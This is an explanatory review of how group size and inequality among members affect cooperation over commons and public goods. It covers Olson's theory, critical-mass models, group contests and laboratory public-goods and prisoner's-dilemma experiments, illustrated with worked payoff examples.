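# Group size, inequality and power in commons cooperation

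## What is a commons, and in what ways can its members be unequal?

A commons is a resource that many people use, that nobody can easily fence off, and that runs down if users take too much. Examples include fishing grounds, village forests, irrigation canals and the atmosphere. Economists, political scientists and ecologists study commons because what is best for each user is often not best for the group. A fisher who holds back, for example, leaves fish that a neighbour may catch. The ecologist Garrett Hardin made the problem famous in a 1968 *Science* article, "The Tragedy of the Commons", where he argued that herders on an open pasture will keep adding animals until they ruin it. Researchers have since described many groups that ruined what they shared and many that looked after it for generations, and they want to know what explains the difference.

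The number of people in a group and the inequality among them may both affect how easily the group cooperates. The economist Mancur Olson claimed in 1965 that small groups, and groups in which one member is much larger than the rest, cooperate more easily. "Small", "larger" and "cooperate" can each mean several things, so two people who test the claim may be testing different versions of it.

### Public goods, common-pool resources and free-riding

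A public good is something a group cannot easily stop any of its members from enjoying, whether or not they helped pay for it. *The Drama of the Commons* (Dietz, Dolšak and colleagues, 2002) gives the example of public radio, which anyone with a receiver can hear, including people who have never given the station money. A common-pool resource is also hard to keep people out of, but what one user takes leaves less for the others. Cole and McGinnis, in *Elinor Ostrom and the Bloomington School of Political Economy*, consider the fishery perhaps the clearest case. The fish belong to nobody until someone catches them. They add that people also use the word "commons" more loosely, to include public goods. In the strict sense, a commons is a common-pool resource.

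Subtraction matters most when a newcomer arrives. An extra listener to a radio station takes nothing from the other listeners, and makes them better off if he or she donates. But when another boat starts fishing on a lake, there is less fish for the others. If the lake can yield 100 tonnes a year without the stock shrinking, ten boats can take ten tonnes each, but twenty can take only five each. So an argument about group size that works for a radio station may not apply to a fishery.

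Many resources are part common-pool resource and part public good. Timber taken from a forest leaves less for others, but the forest also controls floods, and one person can benefit from that without reducing the benefit to others. If people fell enough of the trees, though, they will lose the flood control too. A broadcast is a public good, but its bandwidth is a common-pool resource because too many users congest it. Dietz and colleagues note that bandwidth, unlike a fish stock, recovers as soon as people stop using it. People can also overuse a resource by putting things into it, as they do when they discharge waste into a river or the atmosphere.

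Free-riding means enjoying a shared good without contributing to it, or taking more than one's share of a commons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes cases where people need to contribute resources from cases where they need to restrain themselves. A real commons usually needs both. Fishers have to limit their catch, and someone has to set the limits, monitor the boats and deal with cheats. The rules are also a public good, because every fisher benefits from them, including those who didn't help make them.

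The resource is distinct from the rules for using it. A lake may belong to a government, a company or a village, or there may be no rules for using it, which economists call open access. Hardin's pasture was open access. His critics objected that many real pastures are owned in common by people who know how many animals each of them may graze.

### The linear public goods game

Experimenters often study free-riding with a game simple enough to work out on paper. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) uses a version in which four players receive 20 tokens each. The players decide simultaneously how many tokens to put into a common project, and they keep the rest. Each token in the project then pays 0.4 tokens to every player, whether or not they contributed. *Public goods game* (Giamattei and Llavador, 2020), a guide for teachers, describes the same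 rule as multiplying the tokens in the project by 1.6 and dividing the result equally among the four players.

The 0.4 is the marginal per capita return, or MPCR: what each member receives for every unit that one member contributes. If *y* is the number of tokens each player starts with, *g*ᵢ is what player *i* gives and *a* is the MPCR, then player *i* ends the round with

*y* − *g*ᵢ + *a* × (the sum of everybody's gifts).

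A player who gives one token gets 0.4 back, and so is 0.6 worse off whatever the other three do. A player who cares only about tokens should therefore give nothing, even though the group as a whole gets 1.6 tokens for each one given.

If all four reason like that, each ends with the original 20 tokens. If all four give everything, the project holds 80 tokens and each player ends with 0.4 × 80 = 32. If one player keeps everything while the other three give everything, the project holds 60 tokens and returns 24 to each player. The three contributors end with 24 each, and the free-rider ends with 44, including the 20 tokens kept at the start. A lone contributor does worst, ending with 8 tokens while the others end with 28 each.

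The dilemma exists only when the MPCR is between two limits (Suchon and Théroude, 2025, *Cooperation across the inequality divide*). The MPCR must be less than 1, or giving would pay the giver, and the MPCR multiplied by the number of players must be greater than 1, or giving would waste the group's money. With four players, the MPCR must therefore be between 0.25 and 1.

### Four production functions

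In this game, every token adds the same amount to the shared good, no matter who gives it or how many came before. Many shared goods work differently. The rule that turns contributions into the shared good is called the production function, and economists long assumed that it was simple addition. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other rules, in which either the smallest or the largest contribution determines how much everyone gets. In a fourth type, the good appears only once contributions reach a certain level. The table applies each rule to the same contributions, first with a fourth member who gives nothing and then with one who gives 4.

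| Production function | What counts | Everyday example | Gifts of 10, 6, 4, 0 | Gifts of 10, 6, 4, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | The sum | Neighbours picking litter off a beach | 20 | 24 |
| Threshold (here 24) | Whether the sum reaches a set level | Friends hiring a minibus at a fixed price | No minibus | Minibus |
| Best-shot | The largest single effort | Students who all revise from the best set of lecture notes | 10 | 10 |
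| Weakest-link | The smallest effort | Farmers who each keep up one stretch of a dyke | 0 | 4 |

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian uses the walls of a city to explain three of these. If everyone's work adds to the strength of a single wall, the city's safety depends on their total effort. If the enemy will come over the wall at its lowest point, safety depends on the builder who does the least. If the city has several walls and only the highest one matters, one good builder is enough.

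The temptation to free-ride depends on the rule. A farmer who neglects his stretch of the dyke floods his own farm along with the others, so nobody gains by doing less than the rest, or more. With the lecture notes, one careful student makes everyone else's effort pointless, so the difficulty is deciding who that student will be. A friend who sees that the group is 4 short for the minibus may happily pay the 4 if the trip is worth more than that to them, but would rather somebody else did. Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026), in *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, describe threshold goods like the minibus as a coordination problem because the group can divide the bill in many ways, each stable once everyone expects it, and members may disagree about which is fair.

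The linear rule is a simplification even for the beach, because the first hour of litter-picking usually clears more than the tenth. To model this, theorists let each further unit contributed add a little less than the last.

### Repeated play and the discount factor

Villagers meet again next season, which changes their incentives. Suppose the four players continue round after round with no known end, and each gives all 20 tokens as long as everybody did so in the last round, and otherwise gives nothing from then on. A player who breaks this rule gets 44 tokens instead of 32, a gain of 12, but in every later round gets 20 instead of 32, a loss of 12. Whether the player comes out ahead depends on the discount factor, which is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a player gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's. At a discount factor of 0.9, a loss of 12 tokens next round counts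 as 10.8 today and the same loss a round later as 9.7, so the losses soon exceed the gain. At 0.3, they count as 3.6 and about 1.1, and the total never reaches 12. The losses equal the gain when the discount factor is exactly 0.5. A low discount factor may reflect impatience, urgent need or a suspicion that the group will not last.

Repeating the game does not guarantee cooperation. If everyone knows which round is the last, nobody has a selfish reason to give in that round, so nobody has one in the round before either, and so on back to the first. Fehr and Gächter use this argument to derive the textbook prediction that selfish players will give nothing in any round of a ten-round game. Even without a known last round, a player who expects the others never to give does best by giving nothing, however patient that player is.

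### The number of members and the differences among them

Group size can mean the number of people who benefit from a good or the number who contribute to it, and either can grow without the other. A radio station might have 100,000 listeners and 5,000 donors. Adding people can also change the good itself. If the game above grows from four players to eight, the experimenter can keep the MPCR at 0.4, so that each token produces 3.2 for the group, or keep the group total at 1.6 per token, so that the MPCR falls to 0.2. Players face quite different choices in these two versions, even though the group size is the same.

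Heterogeneity is the general word for differences among members. Farmers who share an irrigation canal, for example, differ in wealth if one can afford to pay labourers to clean it and another cannot. They differ in productivity if one owns a digger and the other a spade, because an hour's work with the digger clears more silt. A farmer's stake is what they stand to gain, so someone with ten irrigated hectares has a larger stake in a clean canal than someone with one, even if the owner of the ten is deep in debt. Farmers also differ in position. Head-enders, whose land lies near the water source, draw first, and tail-enders at the far end of the canal get what is left. Farmers may also differ in identity, meaning their language, religion, caste or political loyalty. Finally, they may differ in power, which is the ability to take first, impose costs on others or decide the rules. Head-enders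 have some power because of where their land is, but a tail-ender whose cousin runs the water committee may have more.

Wealth, productivity and stake fit easily into the game. Give player *i* a personal endowment *y*ᵢ, let each token from player *j* count *p*ⱼ times, and let each unit in the project pay player *i* a personal return *a*ᵢ. Player *i* then ends with

*y*ᵢ − *g*ᵢ + *a*ᵢ × (*p*₁*g*₁ + *p*₂*g*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*g*ₙ).

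Wang and colleagues vary endowments, productivity and group size separately, while Suchon and Théroude limit themselves to endowments and treat unequal returns or productivity as a related but different question. The basic game leaves out position, identity and power, because everyone moves at once, nobody knows who the others are, and nobody can change the rules. To study these, researchers have to design a different game or observe a real commons, such as an irrigation canal.

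In a real village these differences often occur together. The richest farmer may also own the most land, have fields at the head of the canal and chair the committee. But the differences can have opposite effects. Owning ten hectares gives a farmer a strong reason to keep the canal clean, while having those fields at the head gives only a weak one, because water reaches them as long as the first stretch is clear. Knowing only that a farmer is "large" is therefore not enough to predict how much they will help maintain the canal.

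### Measures of success

Laboratory studies mostly report the contribution per member, either in tokens or as a share of what the member had. These two measures can differ when members start with unequal amounts. If one player has 36 tokens, another has 12, and each gives 12, their contributions are equal in tokens, but the first player has given a third of their tokens and the second has given all of them.

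Total provision, the amount of the good a group ends up with, can rise while the contribution per member falls. If a group grows from four people giving 10 each to twenty giving 5 each, total provision rises from 40 to 100. Groups that give the same amount can also end up with different totals. In one design by Wang and colleagues, two players hold 36 and 12 tokens, and one player's contributions are multiplied by 1.9 and the other's by 1.3. If both give everything, the project is worth 84 when the richer player has the higher multiplier and 69.6 when the poorer player does.

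For a threshold good, the obvious measure is the chance that the group provides it at all. If friends need 24 for a minibus, they can give generously and still not get one because they collected only 23. If they collect 40, they get the minibus but waste 16 unless someone returns the surplus.

Field researchers look at the state of the resource, such as the fish stock, the density of the trees or the water that reaches the end of the canal. They may also look at who gets the benefits, sometimes using a Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and approaches 1 when one person has everything. A commons can do well by one standard and badly by the other. For example, if a village's leading families close the forest to everybody else and hire guards, the trees may grow back while the poor lose their firewood. According to Dietz and colleagues, commons researchers who met in Annapolis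 in 1985 concluded that one has to judge such arrangements by both their environmental and their human results.

The same split appears in the worked game. If one of the four players contributes nothing and the others contribute everything, the group still contributes three quarters of its tokens and ends with 116 out of a possible 128, but the free-rider ends with nearly twice as much as each of the others.

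## Why might small groups, or groups with one large member, cooperate more easily?

Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that people who share an interest will not necessarily act together to further it, even if they are all rational and agree about what they want. Each member wants the shared benefit but would like the others to pay for it. Olson gave taxes as an example. Citizens may love their country and want an army to defend it, yet no major modern state has managed to support itself on voluntary gifts.

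Small groups can sometimes escape the problem, Olson thought, because one member may gain enough from the good to pay for all of it.

### When one member will pay for everything

Let *V* be what the good is worth to the whole group, *C* what it costs, and *F* the fraction of the benefit that goes to one particular member. That member gains *F* × *V*. Paying the whole bill is worthwhile if

*F* × *V* > *C*.

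Suppose repairing a private road costs 30 and is worth 100 to the residents in total. If ten residents benefit equally, *F* is 0.1 and each gains 10. Anyone who paid for the whole repair would lose 20, so nobody does, even though the repair would leave the residents 70 better off in total. Now suppose that one of the ten runs a delivery business and gets 40% of the benefit. This resident gains 40, pays 30 and comes out 10 ahead. The other nine share the remaining 60, or about 6.7 each, without paying.

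With these numbers, anyone whose share is above 30% will pay. Three equal residents would have a third each, so any of them would gain by paying, but four would have a quarter each, so none would gain. An unequal group can be much bigger and still have someone who will pay, as long as one member's share stays above 30%.

A "large" member in this argument is one with a large stake. A millionaire who rarely drives has a small *F*, and a courier with a large *F* may not have 30 to spend. So we can't tell from the test whether making a rich member richer would help the group.

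### How much that member provides

Most goods come in larger or smaller amounts, so the member also has to decide when to stop. Olson's rule is that a member acting alone buys more of the good until their share of the extra benefit equals the extra cost. If *T* is the amount of the good, this happens when

*F* × d*V*/d*T* = d*C*/d*T*.

The group would do best to continue until d*V*/d*T* = d*C*/d*T*. Because *F* is less than 1, the member stops too early.

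The residents might also want street lamps. Each lamp is worth 100 to all of them together, but each site is harder to reach with a cable than the last, so the first lamp costs 5, the second 15, the third 25, and so on. The tenth costs 95 and the eleventh 105, so the residents would do best with ten. The delivery business gains 40 from each lamp, so it will buy the fourth, at 35, but not the fifth, at 45. No neighbour will pay for the fifth either, because each would gain only 6.7 from it. The residents therefore get four lamps and a surplus of 320, when ten lamps would have given them a surplus of 500. If the ten residents had equal stakes, each would gain 10 from a lamp, and they would get only one.

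Inequality therefore gives this group more of the good, but one member pays the whole bill while getting 40% of the benefit. Olson called this pattern the "exploitation" of the great by the small, though he regretted the word's moral overtones and meant only that the costs were out of proportion to the benefits. Bargaining may not help the large member much. The delivery business could threaten to pay for only two lamps unless the neighbours chip in, but they have little reason to believe it, because it would lose more than any of them if it carried out the threat.

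Olson admitted that this account was too simple. Someone who has paid for four lamps has less money left and may become less keen on lamps, while the neighbours who got them free are better off and may add one. This tends to stop the largest member from paying for everything. Olson still expected that member to bear a disproportionate share of the cost, and suggested that this might explain why large countries pay so much towards their alliances.

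The pattern can also reverse when members share a harm. Suppose two firms fish the same lake, one with six boats and the other with two. Each boat earns its owner 10 but reduces the fish stock, which costs each firm 6. The owner still gains 4 by sending a boat out, so all eight boats go. The large firm earns 60, loses 48 to the reduced stock and ends 12 ahead, while the small firm earns 20, loses the same 48 and ends 28 behind. The example assumes that the reduced stock hurts both firms equally, which would often be false, but it shows why a result about contributing to a good may not apply to using a commons.

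### Privileged, intermediate and latent groups

Olson called a group privileged if at least one member gains enough from the good to provide some of it alone. The road with the delivery business is privileged. In an intermediate group, nobody gains that much, but the group is small enough for members to notice whether any one of them is contributing. If one of five equal residents refuses to pay, the other four will see their bills rise and may refuse too. Knowing this, the first resident may decide to pay after all. Olson thought intermediate groups might or might not succeed, and would need at least some tacit coordination to do so.

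A latent group is so large that no member's contribution makes a noticeable difference to any other member. Nobody will react if someone stops contributing, so Olson concluded that nobody would contribute without a selective incentive, his term for a reward or punishment that depends on the individual's own conduct. For example, a trade union might fine workers who don't pay their dues.

Olson gave three reasons for expecting large groups to do worse:

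- Each member gets a smaller fraction of the benefit.
- It is less likely that any few members will together gain enough to cover the cost.
- A larger group costs more to organise, because there are more people to contact and bargain with.

Even a privileged group may fail. If several members would each pay for the road repair, each may wait for another to do it. Olson mentioned this possibility but doubted that they would wait forever.

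Olson based his argument partly on evidence from committees, including a 1951 study by John James. In a large bank, James found that subgroups that took action averaged 6.5 members, while those that did not averaged 14. But the bank's secretary told him that the bank kept committees small when it wanted action and larger when it wanted opinions. If the bank chose the size to suit the job, the averages cannot show that being small made the committees effective. James also counted participants rather than beneficiaries. A subcommittee of five senators may work on a bill that would affect millions, so its success is weak evidence on whether goods with few beneficiaries are easier to provide.

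### Goods that cost the same however many people use them

The road example kept the total benefit at 100 when the number of residents changed. This would make sense if the residents were dividing a grant of 100, since each newcomer would leave less for the others. It makes less sense for a road, unless the traffic is heavy. If ten residents gain 10 each from the repair, and ten more people move in and also gain 10 each, *V* doubles to 200 while *F* halves to 0.05. *F* × *V* is still 10, so the existing residents have as much reason to pay as before.

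The road has high jointness of supply, which is the degree to which a good costs the same however many people enjoy it. Olson wrote in a footnote that most of the goods he was studying had a large measure of jointness, but he did not work out what this meant for his claim about group size. *Large Groups and a Tendency Towards Failure* (1989), a critique in the *Journal of Mathematical Sociology*, concluded that the claim does not necessarily follow from Olson's model.

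The sociologists Oliver and Marwell, in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (1988), compared two kinds of purchase a university department might make. In the first, a researcher uses grant money to buy a computer terminal that everyone in the department can use. The terminal improves the buyer's own access by a tenth in a department of ten, but by only a hundredth in a department of 100. If it costs $500, the buyer would need to value full access at more than $5,000 in the small department and $50,000 in the large one. Here the cost of giving everyone good access rises with the number of users, so Olson's claim that larger groups find it harder to cooperate is correct.

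In Oliver and Marwell's other example, someone pays the fee to connect a whole computer installation to BITNET, an early network that linked universities. The fee is the same for any number of users. Oliver and Marwell supposed that one user in 100 is willing and able to pay it alone, and that such users are scattered at random. The chance that an installation with *n* users has at least one of them is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. This is about 10% for 10 users, about 60% for 100 and almost 100% for 1,000. The larger group is more likely to get the good simply because it is more likely to include someone who will pay for it.

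The calculation assumes that people who are willing to pay will do so even if they think somebody else might. An installation with 1,000 users would have about ten such people, and each would rather leave the bill to the other nine. Suppose that everyone in a group values a good at 100, that any one of them can provide it for 30, and that they cannot talk to each other. In one equilibrium, each person volunteers with the same probability, set so that volunteering and waiting have the same expected payoff. Somebody then volunteers 91% of the time in a group of two, 74% in a group of ten and about 70% in a very large group. So when identical people cannot coordinate, a larger group can be less likely to get the good, even though the good is fully joint. Oliver and Marwell recognised the temptation to wait, but pointed out that when the power fails in a neighbourhood, someone nearly always calls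 the company.

### Critical mass

If nobody can afford the good alone, a few people may be able to buy it together. Oliver and Marwell call such a set of interested and well-resourced people a critical mass. They imagined a group of computer users who want a $125 software package they could all use. If every user would give $5, it takes 25 contributors, whatever the size of the group. But if some would give more than others, the group can ask the most generous first. The table shows the smallest number of contributors needed when users would still give $5 on average but the amounts vary, either symmetrically around the average (a normal distribution) or with a long tail of large givers (a lognormal distribution).

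| Users who would benefit | Everyone would give $5 | Symmetric variation | Long tail of large givers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 20 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 25 | 17 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 16 | 7 |

As the group grows, more people benefit but fewer have to contribute, because a larger group has more unusually generous members. The effect is stronger in the last column, which Oliver and Marwell attribute to the skew. They give both distributions a standard deviation of $1, but the frequencies they list for the skewed one imply about $2.2, so some of the difference between the last two columns must come from the wider spread of gifts.

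These are the fewest contributors who could buy the package, and they still have to find one another. Sixteen people among 10,000 may find this harder than 20 among 100. Oliver and Marwell say this would be a serious obstacle if friendships were random. But they point out that rich people tend to know other rich people, and that people whose homes stand in the path of a planned motorway live near each other. Whether a large group can use its critical mass therefore depends on who knows whom, which the table does not show.

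Some studies have found more collective action in larger groups. Seymour Spilerman found that the size of a city's Black population predicted whether it had riots in the 1960s, and that nothing else seemed to. Another study found that protests were more common at larger American universities. This fits the idea that an event needs some minimum number of willing people. But these studies counted events, and a campus with ten times as many students can have more protests even if each student is less likely to join one. The studies are evidence that large groups do act, but they don't show that people in large groups free-ride any less.

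### When groups compete

Groups often face opposition from other groups. *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (Esteban and Ray, 2001) models a contest between groups that each favour a different policy. A group's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort, so a group that puts in 60 of the 100 hours spent on lobbying has a 60% chance. The prize can have a public part, which every member of the winning group enjoys in full, and a private part, which they split equally.

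A larger group has more people to do the work, but each has less to gain from the private part of the benefit. Which effect is stronger depends on how quickly extra work becomes more burdensome. Esteban and Ray measure this with the elasticity of marginal cost, α, which is roughly the percentage by which the burden of one more hour rises when a person works 1% more hours. If α is 0, every hour is equally burdensome. If α is 1, the next hour is twice as burdensome for someone who already works twice as many hours.

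Suppose the prize is entirely private and the group doubles in size, so each member's stake halves. For simplicity, assume nothing else in the contest changes.

- If α is 0.5, members cut their effort by three quarters, and the group's total effort halves.
- If α is 1, they cut it by half, and the total stays the same.
- If α is 2, they cut it by only 29%, and the total rises by 41%.

Allowing the rest of the contest to adjust changes the sizes of these effects but not their direction. Esteban and Ray's general condition is that a larger group is at least as likely to win as a smaller one if

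θ ≥ 1 − α,

where θ is the public part's share of what the prize is worth to a member of the smaller group, and α is the lowest value that the elasticity takes. If the public part is worth 5 to each of ten members and they also divide 50 between them, each gets 5 from either part. θ is then 0.5, and α has to be at least 0.5. With 50 members, the private part is worth only 1 to each, θ is 0.83, and an α of 0.17 is enough. When α is above 1, the larger group is more likely to win even if the prize is entirely private.

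Esteban and Ray did not measure α, but they think it is often high when people contribute time, because there are only 24 hours in a day, and lower when people contribute money that they can easily borrow. Even when a larger group is more likely to win, its members have a lower expected payoff if the prize is entirely private, because each gets a smaller share.

The model also assumes that the first moment of effort is no burden, so everyone does at least a little. In reality, people may have to travel to a meeting or learn about the issue before they can contribute. Pecorino and Temimi (2008), in *The Group Size Paradox Revisited*, added a small fixed cost of taking part to a similar model of a public good and found that large groups then provide nothing if the good is sufficiently rival, meaning that one person's use reduces what is left for others by enough. For example, suppose a group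 is competing for a private prize worth 100, and the fixed cost is 1. Once the group has more than 100 members, each member's share is worth less than the fixed cost, so taking part would leave a member worse off even if it guaranteed victory.

Larger groups may have another advantage if members make each other's work more useful, as a lawyer and a campaigner might. In *Group Size, Collective Action and Complementarities in Efforts*, Cheikbossian and Fayat found that the larger of two groups competing for a prize can be more successful if this effect is strong enough relative to the prize's rivalry, which is how much one member's share reduces what is left for the others.

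### How much of Olson's argument survives

Olson summed up his view as "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests". This could mean that large groups provide nothing, that they provide less than small groups do, or that they fall further short of what would be best for them. A simple model shows why the difference matters. Each member starts with 12 tokens and independently divides them between private spending and a fully joint good. A member's satisfaction is the tokens they keep multiplied by the group's total contribution.

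| Members | Each gives | Total provided | Best total for the group | Amount each enjoys if the good is crowded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 30 | 4.5 |
| 11 | 1 | 11 | 66 | 3.3 |

As the group grows, each member gives less but the total rises, so the claims that large groups provide nothing, or less than small ones, are both false here. The claim that larger groups fall further short of the best amount is true, since the pair provides two thirds of it and the group of 11 provides a sixth. The last column shows what happens if crowding divides what each person enjoys by the square root of the number of members. People give the same amounts as before, but each gets less of the good as the group grows. The total can never exceed 12 however many people join, so even mild crowding of this kind will eventually leave each person with almost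 nothing.

The effect of group size also depends on the production function. With a best-shot good, such as the lecture notes, a larger class is more likely to include an excellent note-taker. If farmers are equally able and have the same interest in a weakest-link good, such as the dyke, fifty are no more tempted to free-ride than five, though each must trust more neighbours to do their part.

Critical-mass theory therefore refutes Olson's statement about size as a general law, but it keeps most of the reasoning behind it. Oliver and Marwell agree with him that thousands of isolated people will almost never provide a good through contributions too small to notice. They argue that large groups succeed when a few members with a lot to gain, or a lot to give, contribute most of what is needed. When one of these members can provide the good alone, the group is privileged in Olson's sense, and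 when several have to act together, they face the problems of an intermediate group. Olson had allowed that a large group might get a little of a good if one member would still provide it, but he assumed that the goods large groups want nearly always cost more than any one member would gain. That empirical assumption may hold for national defence but not for a network connection.

In a commons, a larger group can reduce both what each member gains from cooperating and what each pays towards it. If a forest yields 1,000 bundles of firewood a year, 50 households can take 20 each but 100 households only 10, so each has less to gain from protecting it. But a guard costs 300 a year in either case, and if the households can agree to share the bill, each pays 6 when there are 50 of them and 3 when there are 100.

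## Do larger groups cooperate less in controlled experiments?

In a laboratory, researchers can randomly assign people to groups of different sizes, which they can't do with villages, but the results still conflict. In most public goods games, people in larger groups give at least as much as people in smaller ones. In prisoner's dilemmas with several players, larger groups usually cooperate less. Much of the conflict arises because adding players also changes the payoffs, and experimenters have handled this in different ways.

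### A game grown from 4 to 40 players

When a linear public goods game gains players, either the marginal per capita return (MPCR) has to fall or the group's return on each token has to rise. Wu, Balliet and colleagues (2020) tested both approaches in *Cooperation in Groups of Different Sizes*. They started with four players, each with 20 tokens and an MPCR of 0.4, and enlarged the group to 20 and 40. The table shows how each approach affects incentives in a group of 40.

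| | 4 players | 40 players, same group return | 40 players, same MPCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPCR | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| Return to the whole group per token | 1.6 | 1.6 | 16 |
| What a player saves by giving nothing instead of 20 | 12 | 19.2 | 12 |
| What each player gains if all give 20 instead of nothing | 12 | 12 | 300 |
| Full contributors needed for each of them to come out ahead | 3 | 26 | 3 |
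| Lowest discount factor that can sustain full giving | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.04 |

The last row assumes that players give everything as long as everyone did so in the previous round, and otherwise give nothing.

If the group return stays the same as the group grows, free-riding becomes more tempting, while full cooperation is worth no more to each player. This resembles a good whose benefit to each user shrinks with crowding. If the MPCR stays the same instead, a contributor loses no more on each token than in a smaller group, but full cooperation turns each player's 20 tokens into 320. Three of the 40 players could profit by contributing even if the other 37 gave nothing. This resembles a fully joint good, such as the BITNET connection.

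Wu and colleagues therefore expected larger groups to cooperate less in the first version and more in the second. In their experiment, 820 Americans each played once, online. People in groups of four gave 13.6 tokens on average. With the group return held constant, people gave 11.0 in groups of 20 and 12.7 in groups of 40. With the MPCR held constant, they gave 14.1 in groups of 20 and 13.2 in groups of 40. Only the drop to 11.0 was statistically significant. It is odd that groups of 40 did not show a similar drop, since the temptation to keep tokens was slightly greater there. The stakes may have been too small to matter. Each token kept gave a 0.05% chance of a $2 bonus, so keeping all 20 was worth two cents on average.

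### Public goods games with up to 100 players

Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, compared groups of four and ten. The larger groups did worse when the marginal per capita return fell with size, but Isaac and Walker found no sign that group size itself did harm. Critics could object that ten people are still a small group, so Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, ran 87 experiments with 1,908 students, in groups of up to 100. Few laboratories could seat 100 people, so most of the students logged on at a campus computer every few days to play one of the ten rounds. They earned extra course credit instead of money.

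The table gives average contributions as a percentage of what players had, as calculated in *Cooperation in Small Groups* (Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton, 2013).

| Players | MPCR of 0.3 | MPCR of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18% | 43% |
| 10 | 26% | 44% |
| 40 | 44% | 39% |
| 100 | 40% | 38% |

At the lower MPCR, groups of 40 and 100 gave more than twice as much as groups of four. At the higher MPCR, size made no clear difference. The same table also includes groups of different sizes with the same group return per token. Four players with an MPCR of 0.75 and ten players with an MPCR of 0.3 both produce a group return of 3 per token, but contributions fall from 43% in the smaller group to 26% in the larger. With 40 players at 0.75 and 100 players at 0.3, the group return is 30 per token in both cases, and contributions are almost the same. The effect of a lower MPCR disappeared in these large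 groups, but it returned when Isaac and colleagues cut the MPCR to 0.03 in groups of 40.

The course credit may explain some of this. Students could earn up to three points on their final grade, depending on where their earnings fell between the lowest and highest possible in their group. The highest possible earnings were far greater in a large group, so each token was worth much less credit there. At an MPCR of 0.3, giving everything in every round reduced a student's credit by about 1.3 points in a group of four, but by only about 0.07 in a group of 100. But Isaac and colleagues also ran three groups of 40 for cash, at more than $900 per group, and those players gave even more than the ones who played for credit. Three groups are not many, especially as the third consisted of people from the first two, but the results suggest that the credit scheme was not the whole explanation.

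The computer also recorded a contribution of zero for anyone who failed to log on. In later rounds, as many as 60% of players in groups of four with the lower MPCR failed to log on, compared with about 35–45% of players in groups of 100. So the larger groups' advantage came partly from more of their members logging on.

Olson would have expected nobody to contribute in a group of 100 where one person's gift made no noticeable difference. In the last round, 37–39% of the players in groups of 100 did give nothing, but another 15–20% gave everything. Weimann and colleagues, whose results Nosenzo and colleagues also list, tested much smaller returns in groups of 60 and 100. Players kept most of their tokens, but they gave slightly more in the larger groups. At an MPCR of 0.02, where a player who gives 100 tokens gets only two back, they gave 11% of their tokens in groups of 60 and 13% in groups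 of 100. At an MPCR of 0.04, they gave 20% and 23%.

Zelmer combined 27 public goods experiments in 2003 and found that contributions rose with group size, although Nosenzo and colleagues report that the effect was significant only at the 10% level. In 2016, Diederich and colleagues placed 1,110 people in groups of 10, 40 and 100 and found that group size had a significant positive effect on contributions.

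### Why the effect of size can change direction

Most of these experiments started with groups of at least four. Nosenzo and colleagues suspected that starting at four hid the difficulties of increasing group size, because cooperation may already be hard to sustain among four people. They had 364 students play ten rounds in fixed groups. With an MPCR of 0.3, groups of four gave 11% of their tokens and groups of eight gave 23%. With an MPCR of 0.75, pairs gave 72%, groups of three 55%, groups of four 65% and groups of eight 49%. The difference between pairs and groups of eight was clear, but the evidence for a decline from four to eight was weaker.

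Contributions in each round help explain why the direction changed. When the MPCR was low, groups of eight started by giving 52% of their tokens, compared with 40% in the smaller groups, and contributions in both then fell to almost nothing. When it was high, groups of every size started between 71% and 77%, but contributions fell faster in the larger groups. Nosenzo and colleagues suggest that people give more at first when a token helps more people, but that larger groups then find it harder to sustain cooperation. The first effect can't raise contributions much if people already give three quarters of their tokens.

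Cooperation may decline faster in larger groups because some people are conditional cooperators, who contribute roughly as much as others do. One persistent free-rider can discourage a group of conditional cooperators, and larger groups are more likely to include a free-rider. If a fifth of people are free-riders, 64% of pairs have none, compared with 41% of groups of four and 17% of groups of eight.

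This calculation assumes that people have the same disposition in large and small groups. Li and Noussair (2025), in *Conditional cooperation and group size*, tested this by asking the same people how much they would give in response to different contributions from others, in groups of different sizes. The share of conditional cooperators hardly changed. Participants' answers also implied that they expected others to be more cooperative in a larger group, which turned out to be correct. So a larger group is more likely to contain a free-rider, but its members may also expect more cooperation from each other.

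### Prisoner's dilemmas with more than two players

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player either cooperates, at a cost, or defects. The most familiar versions have two players, but experimenters can add more by dividing the benefit of each player's cooperation among all the others. As the group grows, each cooperator then provides less to each of the others, but the cost of cooperating and the amount each player gains if everyone cooperates stay the same. Both cannot stay the same in the linear public goods game, because contributors get back a share of what they give.

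Larger groups usually cooperate less in this game. Nosenzo and colleagues cite experiments from the 1970s in which Marwell and Schmitt compared groups of two and three players, and Bonacich and colleagues compared groups of three, six and nine. Both studies found that larger groups cooperated less when the cost of cooperating and its total benefit stayed constant. When Bonacich and colleagues let the total benefit grow with the group, as it does in a public goods game with a constant MPCR, larger groups cooperated more.

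The difference also appears when people play only once, with no chance to react to one another. In a public goods game played online with an MPCR of 0.5, people gave more in groups of 40 than in groups of four. In a prisoner's dilemma where cooperating cost 10 cents and produced 30 cents for the others, people cooperated less in groups of 11 than in pairs. This suggests that the payoffs matter even before free-riders can discourage anyone.

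Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in multiplayer dilemmas*, studied what happens when the game repeats. They wanted to know whether size matters even if cooperation is equally worthwhile for a patient player in every group. In their basic game, each player's rate of earning is

10 − 4 (if the player cooperates) + 8 × (the share of the others who cooperate).

Each player earns 14 if everybody cooperates and 10 if everybody defects. A lone defector earns 18 and a lone cooperator earns 6. These payoffs are the same for two players and for nine. A player who defects on a cooperating group gains 4 now and loses 4 in every later round once the others stop cooperating. The minimum discount factor is therefore 0.5 at every group size.

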